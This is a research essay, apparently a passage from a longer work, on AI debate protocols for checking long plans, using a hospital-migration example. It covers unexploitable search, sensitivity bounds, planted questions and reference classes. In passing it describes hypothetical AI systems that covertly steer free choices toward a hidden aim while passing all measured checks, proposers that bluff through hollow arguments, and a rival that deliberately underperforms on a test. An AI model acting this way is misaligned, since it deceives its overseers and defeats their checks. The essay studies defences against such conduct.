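A plan can also do everything it promises and still be bad for the people who accept it. Suppose every patient record arrives safely, but the proposer had 64 choices between options that looked about equally good, such as file formats, training providers and contract lengths. Each time, it chose the option that raised the hospital's cost of leaving the new supplier by 1%. Together, these choices multiply the cost by 1.01^64, or about 1.9, so leaving is nearly twice as expensive. If each choice had raised or lowered the cost by 1% at random, the total would typically have changed by about 8%.

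Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, call such open choices free parameters. They worry that an AI system could do well on everything its supervisors can measure while using the free parameters to pursue its own aim. In their example, researchers ask a system which experiments to prioritise. Its advice is locally sound, but it systematically fails to mention things the researchers have overlooked. Pfau and Irving are mainly concerned with aims pursued across many separate tasks, none of which is dangerous by itself. Extending their concern to the 64 choices within one plan is an inference.

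A plan can lean steadily in one direction without a hidden aim. Before the 1984 gas leak at the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 2,000 people, the plant was losing money and its managers kept cutting costs. Leveson describes how they switched off a refrigeration unit, raised the threshold of a temperature alarm from 11°C to 20°C to match, stopped logging tank temperatures, and halved the maintenance and operating staff. She concludes that a series of decisions wore away the safety margin without anyone deciding to give it up. Bhopal is an imperfect match for the migration because some of those cuts were hard to defend even individually. The operating manual required refrigeration whenever the chemical was in the system, so a critic could have cited it to object to switching off the unit.

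No step in the migration plan is flawed, and everything the proposer claims about the plan may be true, so the obfuscated-arguments problem doesn't strictly apply. The rival can still count how many choices favour the supplier. If each of the 64 choices were a coin toss, 48 or more would favour the supplier in fewer than one in 10,000 plans. But this is good evidence only if the rival chose what to count before it saw the plan. A rival that searches through thousands of possible biases will find a few striking ones by chance.

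The remedy that Pfau and Irving propose has the rival commit itself in advance. It is a game with four steps:

1. The rival chooses a test for some property that will count as "evil" in this round, and keeps it secret.
2. The proposer submits its output.
3. If the output does not have the property, the proposer wins.
4. If it does, the rival wins only if it can produce a similar output that scores as well and lacks the property.

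For the migration, the secret property might be that the plan ties the hospital to its supplier. The rival would then have to write a similar plan that is just as good but makes the hospital less dependent on that supplier. The rival doesn't need to find a faulty step, because it wins by showing a better alternative.

A proposer with a consistent bias will lose to a rival that tests for that bias, so it does better to vary its choices. Pfau and Irving argue that if both sides had unlimited computing power, the proposer would choose uniformly among all high-scoring outputs. They also assume that every bad output has a good one nearby with a similar score, in which case at least half of the proposer's outputs would be good.

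How much that helps depends on how the harm builds up. If half of the 64 choices still lean towards the supplier, the cost of leaving rises by 37% when the rest are neutral, but barely rises when the rest lean away from the supplier. Where one bad output would be a catastrophe, a 50% chance of one is still far too high.

A critic commenting on the post argued that the game could make a good system worse. If the proposer always behaves well, the rival can win by testing for good behaviour and calling it "evil", which would push the proposer to misbehave half of the time. A co-author replied that the rival would usually prefer narrower tests, and that for low-stakes work it might be enough to stop the proposer from repeatedly serving the same side aim. He conceded that making every harmful output rare would require a very strong assumption, and doubted that it holds for backdoors in code. The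 objection seems right for high-stakes plans, and the co-author more or less accepted it.

A simpler way to encourage variety is to reward randomness directly. With unlimited computing power, this leads to the same result as the game. In practice, a system can collect the reward by varying things that don't matter, such as the names of variables in a program. Pfau and Irving hope to prevent this by allowing only tests that fit in a short prompt, since no short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming. They say it is "not clear" whether the game works well when players have limited computing power. In the discussion, one of them suggested training a model to write code with security holes, training it further on the game, and seeing whether the rate of holes falls back to normal.

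### Checking a plan against an explicit model

Some of these defects are easy to find when the plan comes with a complete formal model. In classical planning, a branch of AI research, the model lists the facts that hold at the start, the conditions each action needs, and the facts each action changes. A checker goes through the plan in order, updates the facts after each action, and stops at the first step whose conditions do not hold. For the migration, that takes at most 64 updates and a final check of whether the plan has reached its goal.

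Such a checker would find a single fatal step immediately. It would also catch the clash between step 12, which turns the alerts off, and step 50, which needs them on, because it carries the effects of each step forward. But it can find only what the model contains. If the model of a Mars landing left out the false signal from the legs, the landing plan would pass. A plan that leaned towards one supplier would also pass, unless the goal limited that.

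Uncertainty makes the check much harder. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) proves that deciding whether a fixed sequence of actions has more than a given chance of reaching its goal is PP-complete when the world is described compactly by true-or-false facts. PP is a class of problems about majorities, such as whether more than half of all the ways to assign true and false to a formula's variables make the formula true. A PP-complete problem is one of the hardest in PP, which includes all of NP. A fast method that worked for every such plan would therefore lead to fast solutions for every problem in NP, which few researchers believe is possible.

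The problem is hard because the description is compact. If the model instead lists every possible state of the world separately, the same question is PL-complete and therefore in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. But the list can be impractically long. Just 64 true-or-false facts allow about 18 billion billion states.

A toy example from the same paper shows why multiplying a fixed chance of success for each step isn't enough. The goal is to build a sand castle, and digging a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't, and a failed attempt may destroy the moat. Digging twice and then building succeeds 43.75% of the time. Three digs followed by two attempts at building succeed 65.6% of the time, but moving the third dig between the two attempts raises this to 67.2%. Both plans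 use the same five actions, so the difference comes from the state each action leaves for the next. The example has only four possible states, so these figures can be checked by hand.

The hardness result concerns answering correctly in every case, including plans whose chance of success is extremely close to the threshold. A judge often doesn't need that much accuracy. Littman and colleagues note that a compact model makes it easy to generate a random next state with the right probabilities, so a rival can simulate the whole plan repeatedly. A hundred runs would estimate the chance of success with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, enough to distinguish 73% from 27%. Detecting very rare disasters would take far more runs.

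With an agreed probabilistic model, a rival could show the judge that many small risks add up to a bad plan, without singling out any step. The proposer's best reply would be to dispute the model's numbers, and the judge would again have to decide whether a step works 98% or 99.5% of the time.

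## Telling an honest warning from an empty one

Suppose a judge hears the same objection to two long plans. Each time, the rival says the plan contains a mistake but it can't tell where. One plan is hollow, meaning that a diffuse flaw will make it fail, so the rival is right to object. The other is sound, and the objection is empty.

Barnes and Christiano describe these two situations as almost symmetrical. In both, the judge sees a long, complicated argument. One side says a flaw is unlikely enough to trust the argument, and the other says the chance of a flaw is too high. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is sound, and almost always correct if it is unsound.

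The judge therefore learns nothing from the warning alone. The rival would give the same warning whether or not the plan was hollow, and evidence should change a judge's mind only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. A judge who thought the plan had a 50% chance of being hollow before the warning should still think so afterwards.

### What a fixed rule would do

If the judge accepts every plan that the rival can only warn about in general terms, the proposer gets the same reward for a hollow plan as for a sound one, so training does not favor sound plans.

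Rejecting every plan that a rival says has a diffuse flaw keeps out the plans that do have one, but it also lets a rival defeat any long plan with a one-sentence warning. The debate then lacks completeness, the property that an honest proposer with a correct claim can win.

Requiring the rival to name a faulty step works for ordinary mistakes, such as the wrong unit in step 41 of the hospital migration. But when the flaw is diffuse, an honest rival has no step to name, so the requirement has the same effect as always accepting the plan. The debate then lacks soundness, the property that an honest rival can defeat an incorrect claim.

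In their prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol will reject some correct arguments, because it can't tell correct arguments from incorrect ones when the conclusion depends too delicately on the parts. Whether that is a good trade depends on the stakes. If a failed migration would harm a hospital nine times as much as a successful one would help it, the hospital should go ahead only if the chance of failure is below 10%.

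### What spot checks are worth

The judge can also check some steps at random, although ten clean checks out of 64 barely move a judge who started at even odds of one fatal step. In general, a sound plan passes every check, and a plan with one flawed step passes *k* checks with probability 1 − *k*/64. Starting from even odds, the probability of a flaw after *k* clean checks is therefore

(1 − *k*/64) / (2 − *k*/64).

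| Clean checks | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 43% |
| 32 | 33% |
| 48 | 20% |
| 57 | 10% |
| 61 | 4% |

Checking a quarter of the plan and finding no flaw lowers the judge's estimate of the probability of a flaw by only seven percentage points. The hospital that needs a risk below 10% must check 57 of the 64 steps. The same number of checks helps even less when the argument is longer. With 1,024 small claims instead of 64 steps, 16 clean checks leave the probability of a flaw at 49.6%.

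Choosing the steps cleverly can't help much. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* includes a theorem that limits how well any checking procedure can separate true claims from false ones. For a plan with 64 steps that must all hold, it implies that any procedure with *m* checks has a chance of accepting some hollow plan that is at most *m*/64 lower than its chance of accepting the sound one. With 16 checks, that difference is at most 25 percentage points. A judge who wants to be right at least 90% of the time on both sound and hollow plans needs at least 52 checks.

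The limit holds even if the procedure chooses which step to check next based on earlier results and questions the proposer along the way. It also counts an honest rival's checks, since the proof treats the judge and the rival as a single checker. But it assumes that the checker can learn whether a step is right only by asking about that step. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, describe the same obstacle for a judge who questions one AI system with no rival. That judge has to check every answer if the result depends on all of them being correct.

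So a judge who can check only a few steps needs somebody else to check the rest, or evidence of another kind.

### Writing the whole argument out

A rival can check the proposer's case if the proposer writes out all of it in steps that a person could judge. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post made a similar suggestion, that each side write a detailed argument in advance and the other side quote the passages it thinks are unsupported. Someone replied, agreeing that this works for arguments short enough to write down and calling it close to how people would probably run debate in practice.

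*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) works out what this method can guarantee. The method is doubly efficient because it limits the debaters' work as well as the judge's. In the basic version, as in the cross-examination of a circuit, the judge checks only the step that the rival points to. But some steps call for human judgement, and at each of these the proposer writes down what it predicts a human judge would say.

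If the full procedure takes *T* steps, the honest side needs computing time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. A person supplies those judgements during training. Afterwards the two systems still debate, but without a person, and users trust the proposer's output unless the rival points to a flaw.

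Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this directly to plans. The proposer submits a plan with a step-by-step justification, and the procedure is to check that the justification for each step is clearly correct and then carry out the plan. They consider such problems arguably the most important for safety. In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and the system has to plan a review of the published studies, justify the plan and execute it.

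Writing out every step of the plan helps the judge tell an honest warning from an empty one. Each step is now small enough to judge, and the rival has time to examine them all, so a rival that still can't name a bad step probably has no good objection. The judge can now safely require the rival to name one, which was a mistake when the rival had no realistic way to find it.

People often disagree about whether a step is acceptable, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose the proposer leaves a study out of the caffeine review and predicts that three quarters of human raters would see a clear flaw in it. If the rival disputes the prediction, raters look at the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

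This version requires many more human judgements when a plan depends on every step. Errors too small to notice in individual predictions can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore uses a number *K* that measures how strongly the final result can respond to small changes in the individual judgements, and the number of human judgements grows with *K*². For a conjunctive plan of 64 nearly certain steps, *K* is about 64, so the debate requires about 4,000 times as many human judgements as when *K* is 1. Even when *K* is 1, the constants in the proof would have the judge collect about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step, though presumably nobody tried to make these constants small.

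The guarantee also covers only whether people would approve each step. If every rater would accept the claim that a supplier will deliver the servers by March, the step passes even if the claim turns out to be false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list errors in human judgement as an open problem, along with their assumption that the AI systems can predict human judgements very accurately.

The larger obstacle is how long a checkable version of the reasoning can be. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen (2024) considers the objection that some of an AI system's reasoning may have no version that people can check step by step. He answers that human judgement is itself a kind of computation, so under a standard assumption in computer science, a checkable version should exist and be at most a polynomial factor longer. But that factor can be enormous. If it is *n*^100, an input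 of length 10 makes it 10^100. He also imagines a system that has learned a quick rule from its training data, where a justification that people could check would be about as long as the whole dataset.

The hospital migration shows how fast a write-out can grow. If each of the 64 steps needs 64 supporting claims, and each of those needs 64 more, the fourth level has almost 17 million claims, and the rival would have to read all of them. Recursive debate would expand only one path, with 64 claims at each level and 256 in total, but it works only if the rival knows which path to take. In the software example from the prover-estimator paper, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a "significant sacrifice" compared with recursive debate.

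### Planting problems with known answers

When the write-out is too long, the rival can instead test whether the proposer can answer the kind of question its argument depends on. A proposer with a hollow argument typically makes definite claims about things it doesn't know. In the debate about whether RSA-2048 is prime, the proposer claims that each interval contains no factor, although it has no way to find out.

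Brown-Cohen describes a protocol that tries to expose this bluff.

1. The proposer writes out its argument, with an answer to each question that the argument raises.
2. The rival may dispute one of the answers, as in ordinary recursive debate. Or it may create a similar question with a trapdoor, a piece of secret information that lets the rival answer it easily.
3. If the rival has created a question, it puts this question to a fresh copy of the proposer that has not seen the debate.
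4. If the copy gets it wrong, the rival may continue the debate on the planted question, where it can prove its answer. If the copy gets it right, the rival has to go back and dispute a step of the original argument.

This works well for factoring. The rival picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks the fresh copy about the product's factors. The rival knows the factors because it chose them, but the copy sees only another huge number. If the copy claims as before that no interval contains a factor, the rival shows the judge one of the primes and wins. The judge learns that the proposer makes such claims without knowing whether they are true, and nobody has to factor RSA-2048.

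The method works only if the rival can create such questions and the proposer cannot tell them from real ones. If the rival picks its primes slightly differently from whoever made the original number, the proposer might notice, answer the planted question carefully and keep bluffing about the real one.

Brown-Cohen also gives a case in which planting fails. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled output that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The question is to find an addition to a given text that makes the output match a fixed target, such as all zeros. Anyone can check a proposed solution with one calculation. But to plant such a question, the rival would need a text for which it already had a solution, and finding even one is infeasible. With a 256-bit output, it would take about 2^256 attempts.

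Planting becomes easy if each question can have its own target. The rival picks a text and an addition at random, computes the output, and announces that output as the target. Brown-Cohen suggests that planting is easy here because the rival is free to choose the target, and the same trick works for several other standard hard problems.

He tried to turn this into a general rule and found another obstacle. A rival could pick a problem and a candidate solution at random. If the candidate fails, it solves the reversed problem, so the rival always has something to plant. But the reversed problem may be far harder. Computers can easily determine whether a network contains a route of at most a certain length between two points, but determining whether it contains a longer route that never visits the same point twice is NP-hard, and so probably intractable. An honest proposer could then fail the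 test just because the planted question was too hard.

A reader raised the simpler objection that the fresh copy could just answer "I don't know". It would notice that it didn't know the secret factors, and it need not behave as it did in the original debate. The researchers conceded much of this. For "I don't know" to count against the proposer, someone would have to show that the planted questions are about as hard as the real ones, and the researchers did not know how to make that idea usefully precise. They said they already had a different protocol with better properties. This was probably prover-estimator debate, which appeared the following year and has the rival state its doubts as probabilities.

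A less ambitious form of planting could still be useful for plans, although this goes beyond what Brown-Cohen proposes. The judge could take old migration plans that worked, have someone insert one mistake into each, and see how many the rival finds. Suppose the rival finds a share *d* of the planted mistakes, never reports a false one, and would find real mistakes at the same rate. If it then can't name a mistake in the new plan, the probability of a flaw falls from 50% to (1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*). This is 33% if the rival finds half of the planted mistakes, the same as after 32 clean checks, and 5% if it finds 95% of them.

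A good score would give the judge a reason to think that the rival would have found a flaw if there had been one. But this assumes that planted mistakes are as easy to find as real ones. People plant mistakes they can think of, while the flaw in an obfuscated argument lies where nobody knows the answer. A rival that prefers vague warnings could also do badly on the test deliberately. A high score is therefore better evidence than a low one, but even a high score probably makes the new plan look somewhat safer than it is.

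### Giving one side more computing time

A reply to the 2024 post suggests that weak forms of obfuscated argument are common and can occur in any task that asks for the best of something. The proposer presents the best answer it has found so far, though it may know that more work would uncover a better one. The rival can usually win such a debate if it gets more resources. The reply therefore suggests varying which side gets the extra resources and seeing whether the verdict changes.

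For the hospital migration, the judge could hold the debate twice, giving the rival ten times as much computing time as the proposer in one debate and giving the proposer the extra time in the other. If the plan wins only when the proposer has more time, the judge should be suspicious, because a sound plan ought to survive a longer search for mistakes. If the rival can't name a faulty step even with the extra time, the judge should give its warning somewhat less weight.

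A changed verdict should count only if the better-equipped rival produces a specific step that the judge can check, because extra computing time also helps a rival find more persuasive bad arguments. Doubly-efficient debate gives some protection against such arguments. Its honest side can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power, but only if the proposer can write out the whole argument.

The test works best when the chance of finding a mistake rises steadily with effort. A rival that can examine ten forecasts an hour could get through all 64 in less than seven hours. Factoring is different, because partial work on a huge number gives almost no sign of where the factors are. Even with a million times more computing time, a rival trying the possible factors of RSA-2048 one at a time would cover a vanishingly small fraction of the range, so its failure to find a factor would mean almost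 nothing. According to the reply in the discussion, the gap between finding nothing and finding a factor is very wide. Ruling such cases out would require showing that gaps this wide occur only in problems with extra structure that a protocol can exploit, which nobody seems to have done.

An unchanged verdict is therefore ambiguous, since the plan may be sound or may have a flaw that neither side can find. Planted mistakes could help here too, by showing how much a longer search improves detection. If ten times more computing time raises the share of planted mistakes that the rival finds from 40% to 90%, then finding no flaw after the longer search is much stronger evidence that the plan is sound. If the share barely changes, the judge has learned little from the extra time.

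### How similar plans turned out

The rival can also draw on evidence from outside the plan and the AI systems' debate by pointing to what happened when other people tried something similar. Reference-class forecasting makes this systematic. The forecaster picks a group of comparable past projects, finds out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The method grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people who focus on the details of their own plan tend to be too optimistic.

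The best-known data come from transport. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the actual construction costs of 258 projects with the estimates made at the time of the decision to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in almost nine out of ten projects, and the average overrun across all 258 was 28%.

| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
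|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 167 | 20% | 30 |

A rival who knows how far past rail projects ran over budget could object to a new railway's budget without finding a wrong number in it. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, for which the planners' base estimate was £255 million. Judging by past rail projects, they needed to add 57% to have an 80% chance of staying within budget, which brought the total to about £400 million.

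Unlike a bare warning, an objection of this kind gives the judge something to verify and a better starting point than even odds. In the following example, the record of past failures affects the estimate much more than the checks do. If 30% of comparable hospital migrations failed, each because of one faulty step, the probability that the new plan has a flaw is about 24% after 16 clean checks. If 70% of them failed, it is about 64%.

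A past failure rate applies equally to sound and flawed plans of the same type. If 30 migrations out of 100 fail, a rival can cite that rate against all 100, even though 70 will succeed. To say more about a particular plan, the rival needs a feature linked to past failures. It might show that migrations without a full rehearsal failed twice as often as those with one, and that this plan has no full rehearsal. The judge can check both claims. A rival that shows this has come close to naming what is wrong with the plan, even if it can't say which step will fail.

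The two sides can also disagree about which past projects are comparable. The Edinburgh calculation treated the tram as a rail project. A proposer might answer that trams run along streets and should be compared with road projects. For those, the same 80% chance required adding only 32%, which gives a budget of about £337 million. That is over £60 million less than the rail-based budget, yet neither comparison is obviously dishonest.

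A narrower reference class contains projects more like the proposed one, but fewer of them. If two out of five very similar migrations failed, a standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 5% to 85%, which is too wide to be of much use. If 80 out of 200 loosely similar projects failed, the interval runs from about 33% to 47%, but the proposer can fairly say that most of those projects were not much like this one. Past failure rates are harder to apply to an AI system's plans, because the available records mostly describe plans that people made. If training has rewarded the system for plans that look convincing to a judge, its plans may fail in different ways that are harder to see in advance.

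The judge can reduce disputes over the class by having both sides agree on it before either looks at the results. Sometimes the judge doesn't need to settle which class is right. If the chance of failure is above 20% in every plausible class, and the hospital can tolerate only 10%, the judge should turn the plan down or ask for a safer one.

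## Why plans that need every step are the hardest to check

A judge learns little from random checks of the 64-step hospital migration, because one bad step is enough to make the whole plan fail. Other large claims are much easier to check, even when they have more parts. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* measures this difference with a number called sensitivity, written ρ (rho), and proves that sensitivity largely determines how much checking a debate needs.

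### Two claims about 99 papers

In the paper's example, an AI system has carried out a social science research project and claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if a majority of the published papers on the subject, say 99 of them, are correct and support it.

Suppose the system, as proposer, says that 66 of the 99 papers do. If its overall claim that most of them do is false, the true number is at most 49, so it must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A rival that doesn't know which 17 can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 26% chance of finding an error. If it picks ten different papers, it will find at least one error about 96% of the time.

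Now suppose the system's claim is that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single mistake would overturn the majority, so the rival may have to check all 50. The migration is like this second claim because it needs every step to be right.

### Sensitivity as a linear program

The exact measure, fractional block sensitivity, comes from query complexity, which studies how many pieces of its input an algorithm has to read. Suppose the proposer has divided a claim into *n* parts and answered "true" or "false" for each. A sensitive block is a set of parts for which reversing all the answers reverses the conclusion. Fractional block sensitivity is roughly the number of sensitive blocks that fit into the argument without overlapping, except that blocks can count as fractions.

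Formally, give every sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of zero or more. The sensitivity ρ is

the largest possible total of all the *w*(*B*), provided that, for each part, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.

This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and here the two have the same optimal value. The dual gives each part *i* a weight *t*(*i*) of zero or more, and ρ is also

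the smallest possible total of all the *t*(*i*), provided that the weights inside every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

The first program shows where a proposer could hide errors, and the second shows where a rival should look for them.

If a claim holds only when all *n* of its parts hold, each part is a sensitive block by itself. Giving each of these blocks a weight of 1 yields a total of *n*. In the dual, every part must have a weight of at least 1, so the minimum total is also *n*. The 64-step plan therefore has a sensitivity of 64.

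For the claim about 66 papers out of 99, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 satisfies the dual, for a total of about 3.9. Spreading weight evenly over all the blocks of exactly 17 gives the same total in the first program, so that total is optimal. As the number of papers grows, the total for a two-thirds majority approaches 4, because the errors must cover a sixth of all the papers and can only fall among two thirds of them. The claim about 50 papers has a sensitivity of 50.

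Sensitivity also depends on which side someone takes. A critic might say that the migration will fail because step 41 is wrong, and that the other steps are fine. That claim has a sensitivity of 1, because only a different answer about step 41 would reverse the conclusion, so one check settles it. The proposer's claim that all 64 steps will work has a sensitivity of 64.

### How far small errors can spread

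Brown-Cohen and colleagues arrived at the same measure from another direction, by studying what happens when every part of an argument is slightly uncertain. They were working on prover-estimator debate, in which the rival states its doubts as probabilities. They call a decomposition ρ-stable if, for every small probability *p*, the conclusion has at most a ρ × *p* chance of being wrong when each answer has at most a *p* chance of being wrong, however the errors are correlated.

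The two definitions are equivalent. Let *w*(*B*) be the chance that the wrong answers are exactly those in *B*. Then the chance that the conclusion is wrong is the total weight of the sensitive blocks, and the blocks containing any one part have total weight at most *p*. Dividing the weights by *p* turns this into the first linear program.

If each answer about a paper has a 2% chance of being wrong, a conclusion based on a two-thirds majority has at most an 8% chance of being wrong. But the plan needs all 64 steps to be right, and adding up a 2% chance of error for each step gives an upper limit of 128%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

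### A debate in which fragile arguments lose

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* builds a protocol on this measure. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a maximum sensitivity ρ, a simple rule for combining the parts of a claim, and the number of levels *d*.

1. The proposer divides the disputed claim into parts and answers each one. If its answers don't lead to the conclusion it is defending, it loses.
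2. The rival calculates the sensitivity of this decomposition. If it is above the maximum, the proposer loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, the rival picks one part at random, with probabilities proportional to the dual weights *t*(*i*).
4. The proposer divides that part in the same way. After *d* levels, the judge checks the claim that remains, and the proposer wins if its answer matches the judge's.

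In the second step, the rival can win without naming a flaw. It can prove its objection by presenting blocks whose weights add up to more than the maximum, so the judge doesn't have to trust it. If the maximum is 4 and the proposer presents all 64 steps as necessary, the rival can list any five and point out that each could make the plan fail on its own. The judge can confirm that without knowing whether any of the five is faulty.

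This makes the objection verifiable, unlike a warning that there is a mistake somewhere. But it is an objection to the argument, and it works equally well against a sound plan. An honest proposer is sure to win only if it can find a decomposition with low sensitivity at every level and answer all the parts correctly.

In the third step, the rival needs to understand how the argument fits together, but it doesn't need to know which answers are wrong. In the original form of debate, it had to find the wrong answers itself.

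To see why this catches false claims, suppose the proposer is defending a false conclusion. At least one of its answers must be wrong, since correct answers would lead to the correct conclusion. Correcting all the wrong answers would reverse the conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block. The dual weights in that block add up to at least 1, while the weights of all the parts add up to at most ρ. The rival therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. If it does, the next level also starts with a false claim, and the same reasoning applies. Over *d* levels, the proposer loses with probability at least (1/ρ)^*d*.

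A dishonest proposer may have only a small chance of losing any one debate, but an honest proposer that meets the conditions always wins, whatever its rival does. The judge can therefore hold many debates about the same claim and reject it if the proposer loses even one. Each side does best by playing honestly, whatever the other does. The soundness guarantee covers every individual claim, whereas prover-estimator debate, which handles the same class of problems, guarantees soundness only on average over many claims.

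The protocol can save a great deal of work. Suppose a claim rests on a two-thirds majority of 99 smaller claims, and each of those rests on 99 more in the same way, down to a third level of 970,299 claims. If the sensitivity is about 4 at each level, a single debate exposes a false conclusion with a probability of at least about 1 in 64.

### The hospital plan gains nothing

For the migration, the protocol saves no work. When the proposer splits the plan into halves, both halves must succeed, so each split has a sensitivity of 2, which would pass a fairly strict maximum. But it takes six splits to reach a single step, and the sensitivities multiply to 2^6, or 64. Each debate therefore has a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a plan with one bad step, the same as checking a step at random. For a 90% chance of exposing it, the judge would have to hold 147 debates, more than twice the number of steps.

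The proposer can make each split look harmless by dividing the plan over many levels, but the product of the sensitivities stays the same. A plan with 970,299 steps that must all work has a sensitivity of 970,299, however the proposer divides it.

A better protocol wouldn't help much. The minimum of 52 checks mentioned earlier comes from a general lower bound in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* checks to keep the probability of a wrong verdict at or below ε, whether the conclusion is true or false. For the hospital plan and an error rate of 10%, this is 0.8 × 64 = 51.2, which rounds up to 52.

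If a checker makes at most *m* checks on a sound plan of 64 steps, its probabilities of looking at each step add up to at most *m*, so it looks at some step with probability *m*/64 or less. If that step is then made flawed, the checker sees no difference unless it looks there, so it accepts the flawed plan almost as often as the sound one. For arguments in general, the proof uses the weights in the first linear program to find a sensitive block that the checker rarely looks at.

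A direct calculation gives a slightly tighter bound than the general one in this case. If a checker makes *m* checks and accepts the sound plan at least 90% of the time, there is some plan with one bad step that it accepts with probability at least 0.9 × (1 − *m*/64). It needs 57 checks to bring this down to 10%.

The judge and an honest rival must do the 52 checks between them, even if they can see the whole argument from the start. As in a full write-out, a rival that can predict the judge's answers can do most of them, so a 64-step plan is no great problem if the rival can easily evaluate the steps. The bound matters when an argument has millions of necessary claims, or when each check takes a lot of work.

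### Where the lower bound stops applying

One assumption behind the bound is that the claims at the bottom of the tree are all about different questions. If all 64 steps depended only on whether the new database was suitable, one check would settle them all.

Another is that human judgement is a black box, so the only way to learn what a person would say about a claim is to ask them. Complexity theorists have much stronger protocols for computations whose inner workings are known. But *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls it implausible that these could be adapted to human judgement, since someone would more or less have to "read the code" behind it.

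The theory also assumes that the judge's answer is correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes this assumption in earlier work and instead allows for a person who may carry out a check wrongly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake. These mistakes matter a lot in a long plan. A judge who wrongly faults one good step in a hundred, and rejects the plan at the first fault, would reject a sound migration plan about 44% of the time over 57 checks.

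When the parts of an argument are pieces of evidence, it is persuasive to object that the conclusion is too sensitive because it depends on every one of many fuzzy judgements. A researcher with a good case can usually find more than one reason for it. The objection is less persuasive against the migration, which needs all its steps because of how computer systems work. Its proposer may have no sturdier way to argue for it.

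Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important questions fall into two groups. Some, such as mathematical proofs, depend precisely on every part, and debaters could write those in a language that a computer can check. Others, such as scientific findings based on noisy data, don't depend so precisely on any part, and debate could handle them. Long plans fit neither group well. Like proofs, they can fail at any step, but the evidence that a step will work is often fuzzy.

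### What backup evidence can do

One remedy is to support each step with more evidence. Suppose three engineers review every step of the migration, and a step passes if at least two approve it. If all three approve, any two mistaken approvals can reverse the result. Each approval has a weight of 1/2 in the dual, so the vote has a sensitivity of 1.5.

The migration still needs all 64 votes to be right, and the sensitivities of necessary parts add up, so the plan as a whole has a sensitivity of 64 × 1.5 = 96. This figure is calculated from the definition, and both linear programs confirm it. In the dual, each of the 192 approvals has a weight of 1/2, for a total of 96. In the first program, each step has three pairs of approvals that could reverse its vote. Giving each of these 192 pairs a weight of 1/2 also adds up to 96, and this stays within the limits because each approval belongs to just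 two pairs.

By this measure, backup makes the plan harder to check. Two mistaken approvals out of 192 are enough to let a bad step through, so a random check has a 1 in 96 chance of finding one, compared with 1 in 64 without backup. With five engineers per step, the sensitivity rises from 96 to about 107. No kind of backup within the steps can bring it below 64, because any claim that could be false has a sensitivity of at least 1.

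Backup can still make a flaw much less likely. The table shows the chance that at least one bad step gets through, assuming each approval has a 1% chance of being mistaken.

| Review of each step | Independent mistakes | Worst possible pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 47% | 64% |
| Two approvals out of three | 2% | 96% |

In the worst pattern for the three engineers, whenever one is wrong about a step, exactly one other is wrong about it too, and these mistakes never affect two steps at once. The chance that a bad step gets through therefore depends on whether the engineers' mistakes are independent. In a case between the two extremes, if half of each engineer's 1% risk comes from something that misleads all three about the same step, that chance is about 28%.

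Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest voting over many independent pieces of evidence to make an unstable argument stable. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. In their software example, a coder supplies many tests of a program. The reviewer may not find any one test conclusive, but together the tests can still show that the program probably works.

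They also warn that their protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent. If a proposer uses voting to make its argument stable, safety depends on that independence, so someone has to establish it by other means. That may be difficult for the migration, because three engineers who all rely on the supplier's documentation will tend to make the same mistakes. A proposer that chooses the evidence could also pick sources that look fine individually but share a weakness.

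### Plans that can succeed in part

Sensitivity falls much further if the plan can survive a few failures. Suppose the hospital moves 64 wards separately and counts the migration as a success if at least 58 go well, with the others keeping the old system for another month. The plan now falls short only if at least seven wards fail, so its sensitivity is 64/7, or about 9. If the plan is going to miss its target, a judge who checks 18 wards at random has a better than 90% chance of finding a problem. When all 64 steps have to work, the judge needs 58 checks for the same confidence.

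Many real plans combine both kinds of step. The migration might have four shared steps that must all work, such as setting up the new database, and 60 wards, at least 54 of which must go well. The sensitivity is then 4 + 60/7, or about 12.6. The dual gives each shared step a weight of 1 and each ward a weight of 1/7, so the rival should pick each ward about 1% of the time and each shared step about 8% of the time, or nearly a third of the time for the four shared steps combined.

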